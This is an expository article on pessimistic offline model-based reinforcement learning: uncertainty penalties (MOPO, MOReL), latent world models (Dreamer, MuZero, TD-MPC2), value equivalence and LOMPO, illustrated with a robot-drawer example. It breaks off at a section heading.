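# Pessimistic offline planning in learned latent spaces

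## Learning from logged data with a model, and why pessimism is added

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to choose actions over time so as to collect as much reward as possible. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from a fixed set of logged interactions, and it cannot collect more during training. One way to do this is to fit a model of the environment to the log, then plan or train the policy inside the model. When the observations are camera images, the model often predicts compressed internal vectors (latent states) instead of the images. Pessimistic versions of this method subtract a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain.

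### The offline setting

The usual formal description of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has states s, actions a, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

Suppose a robot arm has to close a drawer. The state holds the arm's joint angles and velocities and the drawer's position, an action is a motor command, and the reward is 1 at every time step when the drawer is shut and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37, and the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following that policy from state s onwards.

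Suppose the log contains a few hundred trajectories, some from human operators and some from an older controller. The mixture of operators and controller is the behaviour policy. In every trajectory, the gripper pushes the drawer slowly and from the front. The support of the data is the set of situations and actions that the log covers, so it includes slow frontal pushes but not fast or sideways ones.

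The agent should improve on what the operators did, so it has to judge actions that they never tried. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, describes this as answering "what if" questions from a record of what did happen. How well these questions can be answered depends on how well the data cover the states that a target policy visits. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of the theory, uses a coefficient for this coverage; where it is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect of coverage by training the same algorithm on two logs of equal size for a simulated running robot. A log from a partly trained policy led to a return of about 6,030, and a log from an untrained random policy led to about 2,700.

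Many offline methods use no model and keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, object that logs are usually mediocre and that the task at hand may differ from the one the log recorded. They want an agent that can leave the support of the data when the gain is worth the risk. Their penalty, on which much of the later work builds, was therefore designed to discourage leaving the data without forbidding it.

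### Why the policy drifts towards the model's mistakes

A learned model is fairly accurate near the logged data it was trained on. Farther from that data it extrapolates, and its errors can make an action look better or worse than it is. In the drawer example, it might wrongly predict that a fast sideways push shuts the drawer at once and that lifting the gripper jams the rail.

Errors of this sort would partly cancel for a policy fixed in advance. But the search keeps whichever policy has the highest predicted return, so it steers away from the imaginary jam and towards the imaginary shortcut, and ends up with a policy whose return the model overestimates. This is called model exploitation. Nothing corrects it offline, because the arm never tries the sideways push and so the miss is never recorded.

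Kidambi and colleagues tested whether a policy would over-exploit a learned model by planning in one with no safeguard. The policy at first did about as well as the model-free methods of the time, but on three of four simulated robots its real performance could drop within a few hundred more policy improvement steps. They attributed this to over-exploitation of the model. With their safeguard in place, the learning curves stayed stable.

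A safeguard needs an estimate of where the model is likely to be wrong, and that requires distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. If the drawer's rail sticks at random one time in ten, more data won't help the agent predict whether it will stick next time, and a good model reproduces this randomness by predicting a one-in-ten chance. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and is the kind that lets a planner exploit the model's errors. For example, the effect of a sideways push is unknown only because nobody logged one, and a few more trajectories would settle it.

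A common proxy for the model's error is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks that start from different random weights and fit the same log. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful but can diverge elsewhere, so a wide spread is a sign that the model may be wrong. The spread can also be small when the predictions are wrong, since networks of the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

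### The penalised reward and its bound

Yu and colleagues replace the reward inside the model with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error at that state and action and λ sets how much the error costs. How large does the penalty have to be? Their answer uses total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Write D(s, a) for that distance between the model's prediction of the next state and the truth. With rewards between 0 and r_max, and taking λ = 1, the penalty is admissible if everywhere

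u(s, a) ≥ r_max / (1 − γ) · D(s, a).

If the condition holds, the return of any policy in the penalised model is a lower bound on its return in the real environment.

The proof replaces the world with the model one step at a time. In each intermediate run, the model supplies the first j transitions and the world supplies the rest. The return equals the true return at j = 0 and approaches the model's return as j grows. Going from j to j + 1 changes a single transition, after which both runs continue in the real world, so they differ only in the true value of the state they landed in. State values differ by at most r_max/(1 − γ), and the model's and the world's next-state distributions disagree on at most a fraction D of the probability, so each replacement changes the return by at most the discounted product of these two bounds. These changes sum to the gap between predicted and true return.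 Subtracting a penalty at least as large as the bound at each step therefore gives an underestimate of the true return.

The sum is over states that the policy visits in the model, so apart from u, it can be computed without interacting with the world. The bound holds for every policy, including one that the search selected because it looked good in the model, so it still applies when a policy exploits the model's errors. A further theorem is that the learned policy's return in the world is at least that of any other policy, minus twice the penalty that the other policy accumulates in the model. The behaviour policy should accumulate little penalty because the model was trained on its data, so the learned policy should perform at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy.

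If r_max is 1, γ is 0.99 and the total variation error is 0.05, meaning that the model misplaces 5% of the probability, then the admissible penalty is 100 × 0.05 = 5 per step, against a maximum reward of 1. (Yu and colleagues let u bound the distance alone and move the constant into λ with an extra factor of γ, which gives 4.95.) A policy that incurs a penalty of 5 at every step has a penalised return of at most −400. Its true return cannot be below 0, so this lower bound is correct but uninformative. The penalty stays below the maximum reward only if the error is below about 1%.

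The problem is worse when the dynamics are deterministic. If the model and the real system each give a single next position for the gripper, and the two positions are a tenth of a millimetre apart, the total variation distance is 1 and the admissible penalty is 100. Yu and colleagues offer a version that uses Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the positions are. This version requires the value function to change by no more than a known amount per unit of distance, a condition they concede one cannot verify in general.

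### What practitioners subtract instead

The penalty in the working algorithm is therefore a heuristic. MOPO trains an ensemble in which each network predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and u is the largest of these spreads. Yu and colleagues chose it to reflect both kinds of uncertainty and say that it has no guarantees. It differs from the penalty in the theory because a rail that sticks at random increases the predicted spread even where the model has the odds exactly right and an admissible penalty could be zero. The user also has to tune λ, which is awkward offline because the obvious way to do so is to test the policy in the environment.

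Their ablation shows when the penalty helps. In the two "mixed" tasks, the logged behavior matches the goal. In the other two, the logged robot runs straight ahead, but the new reward is for jumping in one task and for running at an angle of 30 degrees in the other.

| Task | Predicted-spread penalty | Ensemble-disagreement penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, mixed log | 6,406 ± 35 | 6,449 ± 115 | 6,409 ± 429 |
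| walker2d, mixed log | 1,916 ± 611 | 1,924 ± 752 | 1,421 ± 359 |
| halfcheetah, jump | 4,017 ± 144 | 3,577 ± 461 | −981 ± 5,625 |
| ant, 30-degree run | 2,531 ± 137 | 2,256 ± 288 | 19 ± 49 |

On the first task, the penalty narrows the spread between runs without changing the average. On the last two, the method works only with the penalty. The best jumping score in the log was 1,809, and the penalised policy more than doubled it by going outside the support of the logged data. The ant almost matched the best of its log at 45 degrees but failed to generalise to 60 and 90 degrees.

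The penalty also does not reliably help on ordinary tasks. D4RL, a standard collection of logged datasets for simulated robots, includes a hopping-robot dataset that mixes expert and mediocre behaviour. On a scale where 100 is expert level, MOPO scored 24 on this dataset, the same kind of model-based training without the penalty scored 56 (with very wide variation), and plain imitation of the logged actions scored 112.

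There is also reason to doubt that the penalty works for the reason given. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, which reduces every penalty on model error to zero and leaves no model errors to exploit. By that reasoning performance should peak, but it collapsed on most of the environments.

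Sims and colleagues trace the collapse to short rollouts. To keep errors from accumulating, these methods start each imagined trajectory at a logged state and cut it off after a few steps. Some states are reachable only at the last step. Training uses the estimated value of such a state as a target for the step before, but never updates that estimate, because no action is tried from there. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads to earlier steps and the policy learns to steer towards those states. The researchers also tested whether exploited rewards could explain the exploding value estimates. That would have required the model to produce rewards of around 100 million per step, but the rewards stayed below 10.

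They conclude that on these benchmarks the penalties mostly suppress this fault by accident. The finding doesn't affect the lower bound, because the bound assumes full-length rollouts. But it does weaken the common inference in the literature from a higher score to the conclusion that the penalty prevented model exploitation.

### Halting or charging

MOReL, published in the same month as MOPO, classifies every state-action pair as "known" or "unknown", whereas MOPO applies a penalty that grows with the estimated model error. In theory, a pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be below some α. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks, take the largest distance between any two of their predictions, and treat the pair as unknown if that distance exceeds a tuned threshold. An unknown pair sends the imagined trajectory into an absorbing state,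 HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

Suppose the arm could reach a much better pushing position by passing through two poses that the log barely covers. Under MOReL, the trajectory ends at the first pose. Under MOPO, the policy incurs a penalty at both poses and then collects its reward, which Yu and colleagues count as an advantage of a soft penalty. However, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty, and the policy may then stay in poorly covered territory permanently. MOReL prevents this if κ is large, but it applies no penalty for model errors inside the known region. Its guarantee is therefore approximate, and the bound is loose. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, it allows the value in the pessimistic model to exceed the true value by 990, although no return can exceed 100. In the MOReL experiments, the excess was never substantial.

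Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64 for MOReL across twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 37 for MOPO. The two methods also differ in how they optimise the policy, so the gap is weak evidence that halting itself helps. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the absorbing state, but gives it a reward of zero instead of a large negative one.

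Both methods estimate how wrong the model is rather than measuring distance from the logged data. Kidambi and colleagues deliberately count unlogged actions as known wherever the model generalises to them.

### From states to latent states

So far the arm has received its joint angles and the drawer's position as numbers, but a real arm may have only a camera. A single image does not show velocities, so it is not a Markov state, and the agent must build one from what it has seen. Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, also point out that an ensemble of networks that each predict whole images takes a lot of memory and computation. The remedy is an encoder, which compresses observations into a latent state, and a model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Their method, LOMPO, also computes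 the penalty in the latent space.

If the latent states are assumed to form a Markov decision process, the lower bound still holds with latent states in place of s. But u now estimates errors in predicting the encoder's output, and the encoder's training determines which differences in the world show up in that output. A sideways push and a frontal push are far apart on the workbench, but they may be close together in the latent space if nothing in training required the encoder to separate them, as may happen when it learns only to predict reward. A penalty computed on such latents might protect the return, keep the arm near what the operators did (which is a different guarantee), do both, or do neither.

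## What a latent state keeps: reconstruction, self-prediction and value equivalence

An encoder must distinguish two situations only if merging them would raise its training loss. Most losses in use combine three objectives: reconstructing the observation, predicting the next latent state, and predicting reward and value. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), an overview of the field, groups latent models in much the same way.

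### Rebuilding the observation

PlaNet and its successor Dreamer, two systems that learn control from camera images, train the encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the latent state. LOMPO uses a model of the same family. With o for the observation, z for the latent state and a for the action, the core of the loss at each time step is

−log p(o_t | z_t) + KL( q(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t) ‖ p(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) ).

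The first term is large when the decoder gives the real image a low probability. In the second term, q is the encoder's distribution over latent states given the new image, and p is the distribution the model predicts from only the previous latent state and action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are equal. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) describes this term as matching a prior that depends on the action to a posterior that depends on the observation. The match matters because a latent rollout has no images to correct its predictions. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that Dreamer trains its policy in the latent space without decoding whole trajectories back to pixels.

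The reconstruction term rewards keeping anything visible, including the gripper's position and the colour of the workbench, while the KL term penalises information that was not predicted from the previous latent state and action. If the total loss is low, two situations that look clearly different have different latent states, whether or not the difference affects reward. The encoder is more likely to lose small details. If a catch that can jam the drawer covers 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, an encoder that ignores it gets only about a thousandth of the reconstructed image wrong.

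### Predicting the next latent state

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, do without a decoder. They argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their model predicts the next latent state, and the loss compares this prediction with the encoder's own output for the next observation:

Σ_t λ^t ( ‖z′_t − sg(h(s′_t))‖² + CE(r̂_t, r_t) + CE(q̂_t, q_t) ).

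Here h is the encoder, z′_t is the predicted next latent state, and r̂ and q̂ are the outputs of the reward head and value head. CE is cross-entropy, a classification loss, and λ gives later steps less weight. The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which means that training moves the prediction towards the encoder's output without moving that output towards the prediction.

With self-prediction alone, an encoder can reach a useless solution by outputting the same vector for every image, which makes the next latent state perfectly predictable (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024, *Bridging State and History Representations*). The reward and value terms rule this out, because a constant vector is the same whether the drawer is shut or open. With those terms, the latent state must hold whatever predicts reward and value, plus whatever predicts those same features at later steps. It can omit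 a pattern on the workbench that never affects the drawer.

### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero, which DeepMind built to play board games and Atari games without being given the rules, has neither a decoder nor a self-prediction term. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three networks. An encoder turns past observations into a latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action, and outputs a reward and the next latent state. A prediction network outputs a value and the policy prior, the action probabilities that guide the tree search.

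Training starts from a recorded situation and applies the dynamics network K times along the actions that the agent really took (K was 5 in their experiments). The loss is

Σ_{k=0…K} ( ℓ^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + ℓ^v(G_{t+k}, v^k) + ℓ^p(π_{t+k}, p^k) ) + c‖θ‖²,

where r^k, v^k and p^k are the reward, value and policy that the model predicts after k steps. The reward target u is the observed reward. In Atari, the value target G is the sum of the next n observed rewards, suitably discounted, plus a value estimate from the search. The policy target π is the action distribution that the search produced. The last term keeps the network weights θ small.

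No term in this loss compares a latent state with anything. As Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, the latent state after k model steps therefore need not match the encoder's output for the observation that arrives k steps later. This means that the latent state's coordinates have no fixed meaning, and neither do distances between latent states. Suppose one coordinate tracks the gripper's position. Shrinking it to a tenth of its size and rescaling the weights that read it to compensate leaves all the predicted rewards, values and policies the same and changes only the small weight term, but it brings two latent states that differ only in gripper position much closer together. Schrittwieser and colleagues rescale each latent state so that its coordinates run from 0 to 1, but this fixes only the overall range, not how much of it each feature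 takes up. A penalty that measures distances between MuZero's latent vectors therefore depends on proportions that the loss does not determine. Hansen and colleagues also normalise the latent state in TD-MPC2, so that each group of coordinates is positive and sums to 1.

### Real systems mix the losses

Ni and colleagues show that the three kinds of latent form a hierarchy. If an encoder's output is enough to predict rewards and next observations, it is also enough to predict the encoder's own next output, provided the encoder can update its latent state from each new observation. If the output is enough to predict rewards and the encoder's next output, it is also enough to determine the optimal values. The reverse implications can fail. They classify TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, as self-predictive, but list MuZero as "unknown" because its loss trains it to predict rewards and values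 but not the next latent state. These results are for perfectly trained encoders and hold over all histories and actions, whereas training on a log checks the conditions only where the log has data.

Few systems use only one of these objectives. PlaNet and Dreamer predict rewards as well as images. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, adds a self-prediction term. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes five MuZero models with both a decoder and a self-prediction term, on two board games and three Atari games. The additions did little harm to play. The Go model scored 1,089, compared with 1,000 for a plain MuZero, and Atari scores rose in some games and fell in others.

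A practical reason to combine a value-based loss with self-prediction is that value estimates are poor early in training, and stay poor for a long time where rewards are rare, so a loss that depends on them teaches the model little about transitions. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that a value-based model loss was stable by itself, but that agents controlling a simulated humanoid needed a self-prediction term to make progress. How "reward-shaped" a latent is therefore depends on the terms in the loss and their weights.

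### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what a model trained on values gets right. They start from the Bellman operator of a policy π, which takes any function v of the state and returns

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

with the action a drawn from π and the next state s′ from the environment. This is one step of lookahead: collect a reward, then read v at the next state. Repeating the step many times turns any starting function into the policy's value function v_π. A learned model has an operator of its own, T̃_π, built from its own rewards and transitions. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

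T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The definition places no condition on the next states themselves. Only the average of v over them has to be right.

A small version of the drawer task shows how much freedom this leaves. It has four states, because the gripper is either in front of the drawer or at its side, and the drawer is either open or shut. The gripper never changes position. A slow push shuts an open drawer half the time from either position. A fast push shuts it every time from the front and never from the side. A shut drawer stays shut and earns a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9. The log contains only slow pushes, from both positions.

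A model with two states, "open" and "shut", correctly predicts that a slow push shuts the drawer half the time, and it extrapolates that a fast push always works. A shut drawer is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the policy always pushes slowly, the value of an open drawer is v = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × v), so v = 8.18. If the policy always pushes fast, the model gives an open drawer a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

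| Value of an open drawer | World, gripper in front | World, gripper at side | Two-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always push slowly | 8.18 | 8.18 | 8.18 |
| Always push fast | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The model is value equivalent for the slow policy and for every function that depends only on whether the drawer is shut, but it is badly wrong for the fast policy. A planner that uses the model will pick the fast push, because 9 is more than 8.18, and will earn nothing from the side.

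A reconstruction loss would have prevented the merger because the images from the front and the side differ, although the model could still have predicted the outcome of fast pushes wrongly. MuZero's reward and value terms would not have separated the positions, because rewards and values under the slow policy are the same in both. A self-prediction term would not have either, because the next latent state has the same distribution from both. Any of the three losses would have worked if the log had included a handful of fast pushes from each position, since the same action would then have shut the drawer from the front and failed from the side. This is a problem for a penalty meant to detect missing data, because the distinction is lost exactly where the log has no data to show that it matters.

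### How more policies and functions narrow the choice

Adding a policy to Π or a function to V can only remove models from the class. For example, adding "always push fast" to Π removes every two-state model that merges the gripper positions, because such a model would have to assign one latent state both the value 9 and the value 0.

In the 2020 paper, Grimm and colleagues prove that a model equivalent to the environment for some functions is also equivalent for all their linear combinations, so adding a function narrows the class of models only if it is not such a combination. Each pair of a policy and a function contributes at most one equation per state. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, a pair therefore supplies at most 100 equations, while the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. With 4 suitably independent policies and 100 independent functions, the paper's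 bound guarantees that only the true environment remains in the class, or no model at all if the networks cannot represent it.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, loosen the requirement. Their order-k version compares the results after k applications of the operator instead of one:

T̃_π^k v = T_π^k v for every π in Π and every v in V.

If V also contains the Bellman updates of its own functions, a model that satisfies value equivalence at order k also satisfies it at every multiple of k, and in some environments the higher order admits more models. As k goes to infinity, the starting function stops mattering, because repeated Bellman updates converge to value functions in both the model and the environment. The condition then becomes that every policy in Π has the same value function in both. This is called proper value equivalence, and it requires choosing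 only the policies.

Even when Π contains every policy, many models usually qualify, and an optimal policy in any of them is optimal in the environment. This guarantee still holds if Π contains all deterministic policies and no others. If Π omits even one deterministic policy, the guarantee can fail, because that policy may be the only optimal one.

Models in this class can have physically impossible dynamics. If part of the state never affects value, such as the background of an image, a model can give it any dynamics. In a grid world of four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues sampled a properly value-equivalent model and followed the optimal policy in it. The path contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid does not allow, but the values were right for every policy because the errors cancelled. A latent rollout in such a model can have the correct return even when its path is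 impossible in the real environment, so the return is little evidence of whether the corresponding real path would stay near the data.

### What MuZero's loss secures

Grimm and colleagues also connect this theory to MuZero. For a simplified version of the loss, with squared errors and no policy term, they show that

C · E[ MuZero loss ] ≥ ‖v_π − T̃_π^K v_π‖²,

where π is the behaviour policy, and both the expectation and the norm weight each state by how often π visits it. The right-hand side is the squared error from running the model for K steps and then reading off the true values. If it is zero, the model is properly value equivalent for π, at least on the states that π visits.

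The derivation assumes that the data come from π itself, that the value target from the tree search equals the value head's own estimate, and that the largest value error at any state is at most g times the weighted average error. The paper calls the last a modest smoothness assumption. It is a strong assumption for a fixed log, because a state that π never visits has no weight in the average, but the value error there can be of any size.

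The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, K = n = 5 and g = 1, the most favourable value, the formula for C gives about 1,700. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees an error of at most about 4, where the largest possible return is 100. In a stochastic environment, the loss cannot reach zero even for a perfect model, because individual returns vary around their mean.

Most importantly for offline use, Π here contains only the policy that produced the data, while offline planning looks for a different one. Grimm and colleagues tried to enlarge Π by storing past policies and training the model on their values too, which slightly improved the median score over 57 Atari games. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) reports that MuZero's model generalises poorly to unseen policies, though the policy prior reduces the harm.

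### Randomness and the value head

Recent theoretical work by Voelcker and colleagues shows that MuZero-style losses can also miss value equivalence because they favour the wrong model when the model is random. For each training example, the loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with a target from the world, so the average loss includes the variance of the model's own samples. In the drawer world, a slow push leads to a state worth 10 or 8.18 with equal probability. A model that reproduces these odds has an average squared error of 1.65, compared with 0.83 for a model that always predicts a fictitious state worth 9.09.

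Training therefore favors models that vary too little in the directions that change the value. MOPO's penalty is the predicted spread of the next state, so it would shrink too, although Voelcker and colleagues did not study penalties. Their correction estimates the variance from several model samples and subtracts it from the loss. The correction clearly improved the MuZero-style agent on simulated humanoids and made less difference on simulated dogs.

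MuZero itself avoids the problem because its dynamics network is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic latent model can give exact one-step values even in a stochastic environment. Their proof assumes a continuous encoder that maps different states to different latents, so it doesn't show that the encoder can safely discard information.

Adding a self-prediction term creates a different conflict. Suppose the encoder maps an open drawer to 0 and a shut one to 1. After a slow push, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5, a latent state that no observation produces. The value head must output 9.09 there, halfway between the two real values, or the planner will misestimate the push's value. In general, the self-prediction term and the value term have the same best model only if value is an affine function of the latent state, meaning a weighted sum of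 its coordinates plus a constant.

*Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) shows that, when the value head is linear in its features, the value error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the largest reward error and a weighted error in predicting the next features. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a related result for any policy that can be written as a function of the latent state. "Always push fast" is such a policy, but the two-state model still fails on it because both results need accuracy over all state-action pairs, and the log contains no fast pushes from the side.

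### Is the narrower promise worth it?

The argument for training a model on values is that its capacity is limited. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that models which reconstruct images or predict latent states use most of their capacity on detail that may be irrelevant. Grimm and colleagues (2020) support this with a proof that when a network is too small to represent the whole environment, fitting the observed transitions as closely as possible can select a model with wrong values, even though the same network could represent one with the right values.

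MuZero's results support the argument. It matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. In Go, search worked as well with its learned model as with a perfect one, even with 10 seconds of search per move instead of the 0.1 seconds used in training. But MuZero kept playing while it learned. When its policy reached new states, the next games supplied data from them, so the model was trained on data from the policies it had to be accurate for. With a fixed log, the model may have to be accurate for policies that produced none of its data.

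*VPFlow* (2026), an offline method for reaching goals, builds on value equivalence, so a predicted state only has to lie on the correct level set, the set of states with the same value for the goal. States on one level set can be far apart in the world, and a separate term in the policy's training keeps the policy close to the data.

How much information about the world a value-trained agent loses depends on how many reward functions it was trained on. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maze with a single goal, where a state's value reveals only its distance from the goal and so doesn't distinguish equally distant squares. They prove that in a finite deterministic world, the values for one sufficiently varied reward function determine the dynamics completely, while a stochastic world generally needs as many reward functions as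 it has states. In their experiments, fewer were enough. They recovered the dynamics of three versions of the four-room grid almost perfectly from agents trained on 1, 4 and 20 goals, with the more random grids needing more goals. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four kinds of position goal, and extracted a model from it that was good enough to plan for target velocities, which the agent had never trained on.

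These results weaken the objection that value training discards most information about the world, but they carry over poorly to a latent planner trained on a fixed log. Letcher and colleagues assume the true states are known and study which dynamics over those states are consistent with the agent's values, so their theorems do not cover an encoder that has merged two states. The exact results also require correct values for every state and action, which cannot be learned from a log with one reward function and a narrow behaviour policy.

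## Penalising disagreement between latent dynamics models

LOMPO (latent offline model-based policy optimization) extended MOPO's penalty to camera images. Its encoder is trained to reconstruct the images, so the latent state should include the gripper's position whether or not that position affects reward. LOMPO and its successors therefore show how well a disagreement penalty works when the encoder keeps most of the information in the images.

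### How LOMPO trains its ensemble

The latent state in LOMPO has two parts. A recurrent network computes the first part from the previous latent state and action to carry forward information from earlier images, such as how fast the gripper is moving. The second part is a random vector. An inference network uses each new image to estimate this vector's distribution. A latent rollout has no new images, so a transition network predicts the distribution instead.

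Rafailov and colleagues train an ensemble of K transition networks that share one image encoder, one recurrent network, one inference network, one decoder and one reward head. Training goes through logged sequences one time step at a time. At each step, the encoder and inference network turn the new image into a latent state s, and the decoder reconstructs the image from s. The algorithm then picks one ensemble member k at random and compares its prediction with the inference network's output. The loss is the one used for PlaNet and Dreamer, except that the prediction in the KL term comes from the chosen member. Because each step updates only one member, the ensemble takes no more computation to train than a single model. In any one pass through the log, each member also learns from a different random share of the transitions.

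### Why the members share one latent space

MOPO's networks all predict the same physical quantities, such as joint angles, so the difference between two predictions is easy to interpret. Latent states have no common units. Suppose two models each had their own encoder, and one coded an open drawer as 0 and a shut drawer as 1, while the other did the reverse. Both could predict the result of every push correctly, yet their predictions would be as far apart as possible on logged and unlogged pushes alike. They could also both output 1 while disagreeing about whether the drawer would be open or shut.

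All members share one encoder and inference network, so they learn to predict the same vector for the same image. A difference between two members' outputs therefore reflects different predictions about what will happen next.

The drawback is that the members may agree even where the shared parts are wrong. LOMPO's members are small three-layer networks that take their input from the shared recurrent network. If that network misrepresents the effect of a sideways push, every member's input contains the same error. The members also receive the action directly, so their predictions may still diverge, but nothing in the training guarantees it.

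### The penalty and the policy

After training the model, LOMPO stops updating it and starts on the policy. It encodes logged sequences to get starting points, then rolls the policy forward in the latent space. At each step, every member samples a next latent state for the chosen action, and the algorithm picks one of the K samples at random to continue from. The reward is the average of the rewards predicted for the K samples, minus λ times

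u = Var_k [ log T̂_k(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) ].

Here T̂_k is member k's predicted distribution of the next latent state. To get u, LOMPO computes the log-likelihood of the rollout's next state under each member and measures how much it varies across members.

Suppose two ensemble members predict a latent state with one coordinate. Both predict a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, one centred on 0 and the other on 0.1. If the rollout moves to 0, the two log-likelihoods differ by 0.5, and their variance, which is the penalty, is about 0.06. With the same centres but a standard deviation of 0.01, the log-likelihoods differ by 50 and the penalty is 625. The penalty is 10,000 times as large because the gap between the centres is now large compared with the width of the predictions. Members that agree on the centre but differ in width also produce a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues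 chose this formula because it responds to both kinds of disagreement.

LOMPO's penalty, the variance of the ensemble members' log-likelihoods, does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the latent coordinates. Stretching a coordinate shifts every member's log-likelihood by the same amount, so the variance stays the same. Stretching would change any penalty based on distances between latent vectors. LOMPO's penalty still cannot detect differences that the encoder has discarded.

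LOMPO trains the policy and its value function on batches with equal numbers of real and imagined transitions. The real transitions come from the log, are encoded into latent states, and use the logged reward without a penalty. Rafailov and colleagues found that holding this proportion fixed was important for preventing distribution shift, so both the penalty and the fixed proportion help keep learning close to the logged data.

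### What the theorem assumes

MOPO's lower bound on return also holds in the latent space under three assumptions. The first is that the latent state is Markov. The recurrent network helps with this, but the assumption fails if the encoder misses a small catch on the drawer, because the outcome of a push then depends on something outside the latent state.

The second assumption is that the penalty is admissible. The variance of log-likelihoods is not guaranteed to be admissible, and Rafailov and colleagues call it a heuristic. They also assume that the reward function is given, so the theorem uses the same reward in the true and learned latent processes, and only the transitions can be wrong. The practical algorithm, however, predicts rewards with a network trained on the logged data.

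### Simulated tasks

Rafailov and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which a robot walks, a three-fingered claw turns a valve, a hand flips a pen, and an arm opens a door. The logs held between 50,000 and a million transitions. "Medium-replay" logs contain everything an agent did while it learned to perform about half as well as an expert, "medium-expert" logs contain the later part of its training, and "expert" logs come from the finished policy.

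The unpenalised method in the table also trains its policy on latent rollouts. CQL (conservative Q-learning) is a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log. Cloning imitates the logged actions. A score of 0 means the policy does as well as a random one, and 100 means it does as well as an expert.

| Task and log | LOMPO | Unpenalised | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
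| Walker, medium-replay | 74.9 | 44.7 | 14.7 | 5.3 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 91.7 | 76.3 | 45.1 | 15.6 |
| Walker, expert | 75.8 | 24.5 | 40.3 | 11.8 |
| Claw, medium-replay | 71.8 | 72.4 | 26.3 | 11.7 |
| Claw, medium-expert | 100.4 | 96.2 | 30.3 | 27.6 |
| Claw, expert | 99.2 | 90.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| Pen, medium-replay | 82.8 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 46.7 |
| Pen, medium-expert | 94.6 | 0.0 | 43.5 | 41.8 |
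| Pen, expert | 96.1 | 0.2 | 51.4 | 45.4 |
| Door, medium-expert | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.2 |
| Door, expert | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

The apparent benefit of the penalty varies widely across tasks and logs. On the pen task and the medium-expert door log, the unpenalised method almost completely fails, while LOMPO nearly matches an expert. On the claw, the gap is never more than 9 points. When Rafailov and colleagues cut a claw log of a million transitions to a fifth and then a twenty-fifth of its size, LOMPO's performance stayed relatively stable, while that of the unpenalised method could drop sharply. This fits the purpose of the penalty, since a smaller log leaves more of the environment unknown. However, the paper describes the unpenalised method only as similar to LOMPO, so other differences may account for part of the gap.

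LOMPO scores 0 on the expert door log, where behaviour cloning scores 97.4. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the known difficulty of learning dynamics from narrow expert data. They suggest that LOMPO works on the expert claw and pen logs because little moves in those scenes, so even the small random variations in an expert's actions cover much of what can happen.

### The drawer experiment

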